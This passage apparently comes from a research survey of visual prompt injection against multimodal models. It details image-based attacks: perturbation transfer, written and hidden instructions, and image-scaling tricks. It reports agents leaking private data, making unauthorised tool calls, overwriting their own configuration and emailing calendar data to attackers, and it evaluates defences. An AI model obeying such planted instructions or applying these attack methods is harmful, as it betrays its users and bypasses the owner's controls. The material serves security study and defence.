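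One of the four models, BLIP-2, supplied a third of the pairs, and the program classed none of its answers as disturbed. Without BLIP-2, more than 99% of the answers were disturbed and 1.1% contained a trace. BLIP-2 also accounts for a trend that the paper attributes to using more surrogates. The share of disturbed answers rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. These figures are close to the share of tested models that were not BLIP-2 in each case, which was one half, two thirds and three quarters.

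The paper checked its judge model against another model, Claude Opus 4.7, but calls this second model a "human labeller". The two models' labels for which answers contained the attacker's content agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This does not show that people would agree with either model. The lack of a human check matters more for the 50 traces than for the 2 verbatim cases, which need little judgement.

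Every tested model had also served as a surrogate, so the main experiment does not measure transfer to an unfamiliar model. Liu and Lao tested this only once, by uploading one of their most successful pictures to GPT-4o, and did not keep a transcript. GPT-4o detected the distortion and read the original code correctly, and its reply did not include the attacker's web address.

### Making commercial models describe a different picture

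Commercial models are vulnerable to transferred images when the attacker wants a false description. The attacker takes an ordinary picture x and a target picture xₜ, and alters x until several open encoders f₁, f₂ and so on produce nearly the same vectors for both:

minimise Σⱼ wⱼ · D(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(xₜ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here D measures the distance between two sets of vectors, and wⱼ is the weight given to encoder j. The calculation uses no target sentence or language model. The attacker relies on the commercial model's encoder representing images similarly to the open encoders.

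*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which the source picture shows a pizza and the target shows elephants. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the altered pizza picture as showing elephants in their natural environment.

Several papers from 2026 report that such attacks often succeed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of pictures. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture above 0.5. On Claude Opus 4.6, the paper's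 method succeeded 12.3 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

Much recent work tries to stop the perturbation from depending on quirks of the surrogates. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier methods transferred poorly because they relied only on features from the encoder's final layer. The method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches groups of patches as well as a summary of the whole picture, and varies brightness and colour during optimisation. Yuan and colleagues filter the finest patterns out of the gradient because they consider those patterns specific to the surrogate. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of attack to universal perturbations,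 which are meant to work on many pictures, and reports strong transfer to commercial models.

A model's false description of an image can do harm even if the image contains no planted instruction. For example, if a company uses a model to sort photographs of damaged goods, an altered photograph could lead the company to approve a false claim. But the attacker can't easily find a target picture that represents a particular email address or a tool call with exact details.

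### From false descriptions to chosen sentences

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to overcome this limit with a method called CoTTA. Their target image shows the desired sentence in white letters on a black background. They alter the photograph so that its vectors move towards those of both the target image and the sentence as text. They also add a faint copy of the sentence to the photograph and keep the combined changes within 16/255.

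Tests of the method covered two tasks, with 100 images in each. In the captioning task, the user asked for a description and the attacker wanted the model to recommend something, such as searching for a machine-learning conference. In the question-answering task, the attacker wanted the model to answer "None of the above" to every question.

Later in 2026, Chen, Tsai and colleagues, in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested CoTTA on harmful outputs that had to be exact. In both tests, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document. In the first, the attacker wanted the model to reveal a particular private detail from its system prompt. In the second, the attacker wanted it to call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments, in the format that would trigger the action. Each test had 100 cases per model.

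| Test of CoTTA | What counted as success | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, captioning | Similarity to the target sentence above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 74%; GPT-5: 53% | Gemini 2.5: 81% | Claude 4.5: 7% |
| Ding and colleagues, question answering | Similarity to the target answer above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 82%; GPT-5: 58% | Gemini 2.5: 79% | Claude 4.5: 2% |
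| Chen and colleagues, private data | The output contains the private detail | GPT-5.5: 1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, tool calls | The exact tool and arguments | GPT-5.5: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |

Chen and colleagues also tested three open models, and CoTTA did no better on them than on the commercial ones. Two other gradient-based attacks failed every time on all six models.

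### Why the results differ so much

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap in the captioning task. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the output's similarity to the target sentence above 0.3, although they describe the criterion as requiring the exact sentence. On GPT-4o, the average similarity across all the images was 0.339 and the success rate was 74%. The successful attempts therefore averaged at most 0.46, which is below the threshold that Yuan and colleagues used. A tool call that only resembled the right one would not carry out the attacker's action.

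Scoring matters much less in the question-answering task, where the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.820 and the success rate was 82%. The successful answers must therefore have matched the target almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 show the same pattern, so CoTTA can make some commercial models give a short answer the attacker has chosen.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. "None of the above" is a short and natural reply to a test question. In captioning, the user asks what the picture shows, so a model that repeats the faint sentence is partly doing what the user asked. Chen and colleagues' images had to divert the model from a specific question about a document. They also had to work despite a system prompt that prohibited revealing the private data or, in the other test, allowed the tool call only if the user's request required it.

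A comparison in Ding and colleagues' paper also suggests that the success rate depends on the task. They cite reports that two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeed more than 90% of the time when the aim is to make a commercial model such as GPT-4o describe another natural picture. When they used a picture of a sentence as the target instead, M-Attack made GPT-4o produce the sentence 32% of the time and FOA-Attack 42%.

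Some of CoTTA's success also comes from written text. Without the faint copy of the sentence, its success rate on GPT-4o in the captioning task fell from 74% to 54%, so the perturbation alone still transferred considerably.

Other differences make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from the tasks and the scoring. No model appears in both papers, and Chen and colleagues tested newer commercial models. They also ran CoTTA as a comparison for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. Their documents may also have suited CoTTA poorly, because it can optimise images only at the low resolution that its surrogate encoders accept.

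Chen and colleagues built another attack, TransferEns, to test whether resolution was the problem. It optimises an image directly for the target output on three open surrogate vision-language models that accept larger images, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. It still had a 0% success rate on all six targets, even though two of them, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, belong to the same families as two of the surrogates. The remaining attack, ARE, uses four open encoders as surrogates and also never succeeded.

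### Possible reasons why exact outputs do not transfer

Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs may explain the failures. A classifier with 1,000 categories has only 1,000 possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000^20, or about 10^103, possible outputs of 20 tokens. A perturbation that pushes an image in roughly the right direction can put it in the intended category on another classifier, but an attack that tries to trigger a tool call can fail if a single token is wrong.

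Small differences between models could add up as the target gets longer. Suppose a transferred image gives each token of the target a 90% chance of appearing if all the earlier tokens were correct. A target of 5 tokens would then appear in full 59% of the time, one of 20 tokens 12% of the time, and one of 50 tokens 0.5% of the time. This pattern would fit CoTTA's success with short answers and its failure with tool calls.

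This explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would vary the length of the target message while keeping the model, the picture and the user's request the same. The number of possible outputs can't be the whole explanation, because attackers who have the model's weights face just as many and still obtain the exact message almost every time. Differences between the surrogate and the target model must also contribute. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even though many different harmful answers, rather than one exact string, would have counted as success.

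Schaeffer and colleagues propose a different reason. An image can take many more forms than a short text, so the search may find one that exploits only details specific to the attacked models. This would also explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one.

According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), an image acts on a language model much like a direct change to its internal state. Such a change may not have the same effect on another model, whereas all these models learned to process words. The researchers tested this explanation by optimising text jailbreaks on Prismatic models, between which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. The text jailbreaks could transfer, especially between models built on language models from the same family.

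Chen and colleagues' other results fit this account. Their own attack, which writes readable text into the image, produced exact tool calls in at least 47% of cases on each of the six models. The models could therefore produce the required output when the image supplied it in words.

This account does not easily explain the successful attacks on picture descriptions, which also rely on perturbations and contain no words. Encoders trained on similar photographs may represent familiar objects in similar ways. If so, an image optimised to resemble elephants to several open encoders would also resemble elephants to a commercial one. Models would have no such shared representation for an image optimised to make a particular language model call a tool.

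## Instructions written in an image

Current vision-language models can read text in images, so an attacker can steer them by writing words into a picture, without the target's weights or a surrogate model. In 2021, researchers used written words to make a model misname objects. By 2026, they could use the same method to make commercial models disclose private data and issue the exact tool calls the researchers wanted.

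### Labels that change what a model sees

OpenAI trained CLIP, the encoder in many open vision-language models, to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture x into a vector f(x) and a piece of text t into a vector g(t). To classify a picture, it compares f(x) with the vector of every possible label and picks the label with the highest similarity:

cos(f(x), g(t)) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

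CLIP learned to recognise written words during this training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual neurons that respond both to an object and to its written name. OpenAI's announcement of the findings, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. A word written in a picture can therefore push the picture's vector towards the wrong label.

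Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP identified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. In a larger test, the team printed the same text eight times across each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the model's top answer changed to the category they were targeting. CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". Each text altered only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The best attacks succeeded on 97% of the photographs.

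Later research traced the weakness to particular parts of the encoder. According to *Not What You Asked For*, a 2026 paper on household robots, specialised components in CLIP's later layers carry information about written words into the vector that summarises the whole picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses those components as a defence, which requires no retraining. This could suit a system that only has to recognise objects, but it is less suited to an assistant that has to read forms to answer questions about them.

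Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how far the problem extends to newer models. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and asked each model to choose between the object and the word. As a control, they repeated the test with the writing covered. Across 99 models of CLIP's type, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the writing was visible. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, which means it chose the written word in about two thirds of the photographs, compared with the half expected from guessing.

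Commercial assistants did much better. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 99.3% to 91.1%. A larger language model seems to help. The LLaVA models all used the CLIP encoder that had scored 34%, yet the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 58% and the one with 34 billion scored 85%. The encoder's vectors must still contain enough information to tell the object from the note, and a larger language model makes better use of it.

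### From labels to instructions

Larger models are also better at following instructions, which makes them more vulnerable to instructions written in an image. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, gave several older models a picture of a tiger with an instruction written on it. Every model could read the text when asked. When the instruction was to reply with a greeting instead of describing the picture, a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 obeyed, but LLaVA models with up to 32 billion parameters did not. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed a harder instruction, to answer as though the tiger were a cat.

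The pattern also appears in newer models. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, tested 12 models on instructions placed in everyday scenes. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 were the most susceptible. So although larger models are less likely to mistake an apple for an iPod because of a note, they may be more likely to follow instructions in one.

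Success also depends on what the user has asked for. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), the user's message tells the model to follow the instructions in the image. As in other jailbreaks, those instructions therefore don't have to override a different request from the user.

*Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack without a competing task. The target is a service that looks up pictures in a private collection and returns an image based on what it finds. The attacker submits a harmless typed request with a picture that contains the real instruction, which is to copy the private image. Filters that check only typed text miss it. One run of 2,500 queries reconstructed up to 611 different radiology images. The attacker lost "close to nothing" by moving the instruction from the text to the image.

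Zhang and colleagues found that models favour text when it conflicts with an image. Jica and colleagues' attack is consistent with this finding, because the attacker also writes the typed request, which is harmless filler and does not conflict with the image.

### A planted instruction against a real request

*Repeat-After-Me*, by Chen and colleagues, combines four conditions that make an attack on an assistant realistic: the user asks a specific question about an image, the attacker controls only that image, the attacker wants an exact and harmful output, and the attacker has only black-box access to the model. Each earlier attack the paper reviews either dropped at least one of these conditions or, like the gradient-based attacks, was much less effective when the team tested it under all four.

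The team used the same two scenarios in which CoTTA had mostly failed, one for private data and one for exact tool calls. The 100 scanned documents and their questions came from DocVQA, a public collection. In the private-data scenario, the team tried to extract ten details from each of ten fictional people's profiles, such as a health condition or a financial event. In the tool-call scenario, each document came with a different target action, such as transferring money or deleting a code repository. An attempt did not count if the model only wrote the call as ordinary text or said it would make it.

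### Supplying the output instead of arguing for it

An ordinary planted instruction describes what the attacker wants. The model has to read it, treat it as an instruction rather than part of the document, give it priority over the user's question, and then work out the required output. Chen and colleagues try to shorten this process by adding a single line at the top of the document that supplies the desired output and asks the model to reproduce it. The model can do this and still answer the user's question.

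An attacker who wants a tool call knows the full output in advance and can supply all of it. The attacker doesn't know the user's private data, so a line meant to extract it supplies only the start of a sentence that the data would complete. Models often finish such a sentence once they have begun it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the user's question about the document and then described the suspension of the fictional user's nursing licence.

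If the line does not work, an automated search revises it:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes 32 variations of the current line.
2. The software adds each variation to the document and sends the result to the target model with the user's question.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, now acting as judge, scores each reply from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the attacker's goal.
4. The search stops if a reply meets the threshold for success. Otherwise, the best variation becomes the starting point for the next round.

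The search runs for at most 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries per document. A fixed check of the output, not the judge's score, determines whether the attack counts as a success. Chen and colleagues also built a library of 32 wordings based on lines that had worked, which gave later searches a better starting point.

The table gives the results of the full attack in both scenarios. For tool calls, it also shows how success rose as the team added each part of the method. The plain instructions follow the style of VPI-Bench, a test for computer-use agents.

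| Model | Private data, full attack | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, supplied output | Tool call, with library | Tool call, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
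| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% |

Supplying the output raised the average success rate for tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7% without any search. Most of that gain came from the three open models. The rate rose only from 0% to 4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and fell from 9% to 6% on GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the attack's success on these two models came from the search. The library's results may overstate how well stored wordings would work on new documents, because the team was still adding successful wordings to it during the full attack on the same test.

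The search also found lines that departed from the original idea because they didn't show the model a tool call to copy. One that worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro presented the deletion of a repository as the user's own request. Another that worked against GPT-5.5 was a plain request for a bank transfer. These look more like ordinary planted instructions that the search had worded well, so it is unclear how much of the final success depends on giving the model output to copy.

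Successful attacks on the two safest models took a median of 17 rounds of search (about 540 queries) for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12 rounds (about 380 queries) for GPT-5.5. The median was one round for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B.

These rates also count success over many attempts, so they don't give the chance that one prepared image works once. A result of 47% means that the search found a working image for 47 of the 100 documents, with up to 1,600 tries on each. An attacker who can test images in advance benefits from these repeated tries, because only the final image has to reach the victim.

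### When the attacker cannot rehearse

In the main test, the search had access to the target model's answers on the same document and question used for scoring. An attacker who sends a malicious invoice rarely knows what the recipient will ask the model about it. Chen and colleagues therefore took lines from the tool-call scenario, placed them on other randomly chosen documents and paired them with different questions. GPT-5.5 still made the exact tool call in 30% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56%, about two thirds of the original rates.

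The attacker may also not know which model the victim uses. Images prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a little under half the rates achieved by searching on those models directly. The paper's text describes 46% as the share of images that worked on Claude and also worked on Gemini, but its table shows that 46% is the 39% success rate on Gemini divided by the 85% achieved by searching on Gemini directly.

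Written words transfer much better than gradient-based perturbations, which produced the exact tool call in at most 10% of cases on the same models. Each experiment changed either the document and question or the model. An attacker who knows none of these faces both changes at once and would probably succeed even less often.

### An agent in a chat channel

The team also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can take part in chats. It was connected to a public channel on Discord, a chat platform. The attacker was another member of the channel who could send it text and images. OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model from following instructions from outside sources, and the software adds further warnings around messages from strangers.

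The goal was to make the assistant overwrite one of its configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into its system prompt whenever it starts, so a sentence planted there has the same authority as the owner's settings until someone removes it. The planted sentences permitted actions the owner had not authorised, such as running commands from a particular website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model issued the exact call and wrote nothing else in the channel that might alert a person.

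| Model | Text alone | Text with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The text-only attack also used an automated search, so a lack of effort alone doesn't explain its failure on GPT-5.5. In the combined attack, the text was a fixed message designed to make what followed appear to come from the owner, and the search revised only the image.

The attacker had more control here than in the document tests, writing both the message and the image, so there was no competing request from the owner. Chen and colleagues report no result for the image alone, so it is unclear how well it would have worked without the text. The figures show that adding an image can defeat protections that had stopped text alone.

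The team then sent one of the resulting images, with one text message, to a real OpenClaw agent connected to Discord. The agent overwrote its own configuration, and a follow-up request made it download and run a malicious script. This was a single demonstration in an isolated environment with made-up data, so it shows that the attack can work on the real software, but not how often it would.

### Position, size and contrast

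The attacker's line has to be conspicuous to work well on some models. Chen and colleagues measured this in the tool-call scenario by changing one property of the line at a time. By default, the line ran across the top of the document in full contrast, sized to fit without wrapping.

| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
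| In the centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| On the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Lowest contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Size and contrast probably matter because they affect how well the model can read the line. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) measures this by comparing the vector of an image of text with the vector of the same text typed. The further apart the two vectors were, the less often the attack succeeded, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the model. Those attacks were jailbreaks, but the model's ability to read the words matters equally when a third party has planted them.

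Legibility can't easily explain the effect of position, because large letters are as readable in the middle of a page as at the top. A model may be more likely to treat a line above a document as a comment on it and a line inside the document as part of its contents, but the experiment does not test this. The paper also does not describe a new search for each position, so some of the drop may come from moving a line that the search had fitted to the top of the page.

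An attacker has to make the line large and clear for it to work on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a user who looks at the document can read it. Users of Gemini 3.1 Pro have much less protection, because a line that nearly matched the colour of the page still triggered the tool call in 77% of cases.

### Warnings, blurring and transcripts

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences on their images for the tool-call scenario. Two add a warning to the system prompt. One tells the model to treat all text in images as data, and the other tells it to call a tool only when the user's current message explicitly asks for it. Two others blur the planted line, one with strong JPEG compression and the other by halving the image's resolution and then enlarging the image again.

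The other three use a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe the document, then give the target model this transcript along with the original image. In two versions, GPT-5-mini leaves out anything that looks like a planted instruction, and one of these also warns the target model to ignore any instruction that appears only in the image. The third keeps the full transcript and labels it as untrusted data at the beginning and end.

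| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: text in images is data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Warning: call tools only for the user | 8% | 46% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 24% | 21% | 65% |
| Halved resolution | 25% | 4% | 57% |
| Filtered transcript | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript with warning | 3% | 32% | 16% |
| Full transcript labelled as untrusted | 6% | 21% | 5% |

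None of the defences brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. Warnings worked fairly well on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly at all on GPT-5.5, which still made the attacker's call in 46% of cases when the warning about tools described the kind of line used in the attack. Halving the resolution cut the rate to 4% on GPT-5.5 but left it at 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the earlier results, in which the attack failed on GPT-5.5 when the letters were small but worked almost as well on Gemini.

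Combining a warning with a lower resolution might protect more models, but the team did not test this. Blurring also makes it harder for an assistant to read small print. The comparison covers only the attack success rate, not how many ordinary questions the models still answered correctly under each defence.

The labelled transcript gave the most consistent protection. It did better than the filtered transcript on every model, even though it still contained the attacker's line. Filtering removes the line from the transcript, but the target model can still read it in the original image. The added warning cut the attack's success rate from 19% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling these models what not to trust seems to have helped more than removing the line from the transcript.

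All of these figures come from images that the search had optimised against undefended models. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the search with the defences in place, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. On Claude Opus 4.7 without any defence, lines from the library worked in 6% of cases, and the search raised this to 47%. A defence that now holds the rate at 6% might lose much of its advantage if the search were run against it.

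### Tool results and newer models

Every document in the main test reached the model as part of the user's turn, as happens when a person attaches a file. An agent that opens a web page or an email on its own may receive the image as a tool result. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but they expect the attack to be less effective because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's messages.

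The team reported the weakness to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and newer models may resist it better. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 4.8 across its safety tests for agents, with the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites company figures showing that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

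These figures cover prompt injection in general, with no separate rate for instructions written in images, and The Decoder's example is hidden text on a web page. The figures also do not show how well Opus 5 would resist a search as long as Chen and colleagues', which needed a median of more than 500 queries to find an image that worked on Opus 4.7.

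## Instructions that people looking at the image cannot see

To hide an instruction from the user, an attacker needs a difference between what the user sees and what the model receives. The attacker can write the instruction in a colour that barely differs from the background, which a model may still read because it computes on exact pixel values. A model may also be able to read letters that are too small or blurred for a person. Preprocessing can create the largest difference, because the model may receive a picture that the user never saw.

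### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Software that shrinks an image for a model may ignore most of the original pixels, depending on the method it uses.

Suppose software shrinks a row of eight light grey pixels, each with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, to two pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each group of four. If it copies the third and the seventh, an attacker can make the whole result black by changing only those two. Averaging each group would instead produce a somewhat darker grey.

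| Original row | After copying the third and seventh pixels | After averaging each group of four |
|---|---|---|
| 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 | 200 200 | 200 200 |
| 200 200 0 200 200 200 0 200 | 0 0 | 150 150 |

This is an example of aliasing, in which two different patterns give the same samples because the samples are too far apart. The altered row has a black pixel in every group of four, and the software samples exactly those pixels, so it gets the same two values as it would from a solid black row. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a pattern unambiguously only if their rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the pattern.

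Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this as the root cause of image-scaling attacks and worked out how few pixels an attacker has to control. Suppose the software shrinks an image by a factor β in each direction and computes each new pixel from a window σ pixels wide. The share r of original pixels that affect the result then has an upper limit:

r ≤ σ² / β²

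When the software copies single pixels (σ = 1) and shrinks the image by a factor of 4, at most one pixel in 16 affects the result. The photograph in the earlier Gemma 4 example shrank by a factor of about 4.4, so with this method about 5% of its pixels would determine everything the model received.

The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a harmless picture S that makes the shrunken version match a target picture T, with ε as the largest mismatch the attacker accepts:

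minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε for every pixel

This calculation doesn't involve an AI model, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final image size, and can work out both by sending test images to the system. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though these details were hidden from the attacker.

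Quiring and colleagues also tested whether people notice the hidden picture. They showed altered photographs to 36 participants, who chose which of three kinds of object they could see: the one in the original photograph, the one in the hidden picture or an unrelated one. When the software libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow did the scaling, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the image shrank by a factor of more than 5. With two of the standard scaling methods in a third library, Pillow, they always noticed. Pillow widens its window as the image shrinks, so every original pixel affects the result and the attacker has to change so many that people notice.

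The targets in that study were photographs meant to fool an image classifier, so the study doesn't show how well people would spot a hidden sentence.

### Hidden instructions in commercial assistants

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a post by a security company, applies the technique to prompt injection. The pictures look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the system has shrunk them. The team first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to find out which scaling method each product used. The attack then worked on six products or interfaces:

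- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, used through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded a picture, and the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects AI models to other software. Gemini CLI offered no preview, so the user could not see the shrunken picture. Besides the hidden text, the attack depended on Zapier's default configuration, which told Gemini CLI to approve every Zapier action without asking.

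Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture, which could falsely reassure a user who checked. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for any product and reports no response from Google or Genspark. It says the problem extends far beyond the systems it tested, and it has released a tool that generates such images. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists audio transformations and dithering (which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots) as other preprocessing steps that attackers could exploit.

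### Faint text in screenshots and code repositories

An attacker can also hide text without relying on scaling, by giving it nearly the same colour as its background. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described this attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib put faint instructions in an image on a page, and when a user took a screenshot, the assistant carried out the instructions with its browser tools.

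Comet's code is not public, so Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how the assistant read the text. They suspect it used optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of words into text. If so, the planted instruction may have reached the model as text, which models favoured in Zhang and colleagues' conflict tests.

Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Their post includes one demonstration but no success rate or reply from Perplexity. It also reports that Fellou, another AI browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open.

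DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, claims to have found a similar weakness, called InkJect, in coding assistants. Davison (2026) relays the company's account in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something based on that repository, the model retrieves the image. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that would have let the attacker in.

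According to DeepKeep, the attack affects GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company says success varied between these models, but the article doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts. DeepKeep disclosed the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its examples include white text on a white background. The shades must have differed slightly, because in an ordinary picture, letters in exactly the background colour would leave nothing in the pixels for a model to read. The company also says that skewing the text was enough to defeat security scanners that rely on OCR, while the models could still read it.

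DeepKeep's technology chief says the models would refuse the same kind of attack if it came as text. But in *Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from Cisco, which makes networking and security products, harmful requests succeeded more often as text than as images on the somewhat older models GPT-4o (36% against 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% against 22%). Those requests were jailbreaks, however, and a planted coding instruction may not trigger the same refusals.

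### How concealment weakens the attack

Text that is harder for people to see is usually harder for models to read too. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this on GPT-4-turbo by writing instructions across photographs in bright purple. All twelve wordings they tried succeeded in at least 73% of attempts. When they shrank the letters of the eight best wordings, the average success rate fell to 38% at the largest of five small sizes and to zero at the smallest.

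The team also tried three ways of matching the letters to the background, each with a small change in brightness so the model could still detect them.

| Colour of the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |
| Each letter in the average colour of the patch behind it | 25% |
| All letters in the average colour of the whole region | 64% |

The most successful method gave every letter the same colour, which probably made their shapes easier to recognise. The 64% rate also depended on a phrase telling the model to ignore the objects in that particular photograph. Without it, the rate was 41%. Lower contrast also reduced the rate, from 64% when the letters were 20 brightness levels away from the region's average (on a scale from 0 to 255) to 52% at 15 levels and 18% with no difference. Letters in the average colour can still show up slightly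 wherever the background is lighter or darker than average.

These rates probably overstate the danger to someone who asks a real question, because the tests gave the model no user task to follow instead of the hidden text. Nagaraja and colleagues also describe the text as nearly invisible, but they did not test it on human viewers.

Hiding text also reduces its effect much more on some models than on others. In Chen and colleagues' contrast test, the faintest line failed completely on two models but kept most of its effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who knows that the victim uses Gemini can therefore hide the text with little loss of effect, while one who doesn't know the model risks complete failure.

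Scaling attacks largely avoid this trade-off. The user sees the full-size image and the model receives a shrunken copy, so the letters can be bold in the copy and almost absent from the original. But the attacker has to know the scaling method and use an image large enough for the system to shrink it considerably.

### Making degraded text legible to a model

A second Cisco paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tests whether a perturbation can help a model read text that is too small, blurred or rotated. Shrinking the letters from 20 pixels to 6 lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 16.4% to 1.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 73.8% to 15.0% on Mistral-Large-3.

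To reverse this, the researchers alter the degraded image x so that its vector moves closer to the vector of the same request t as typed text. They average the similarity over four open models that turn both images and text into vectors, with fⱼ as the image encoder and gⱼ as the text encoder of model j:

maximise ¼ Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(x + δ), gⱼ(t)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 32/255 for every pixel value i

The calculation takes about two and a half hours per image and requires no access to the target model. The table gives the success rates before and after the perturbation for 50 requests in each setting.

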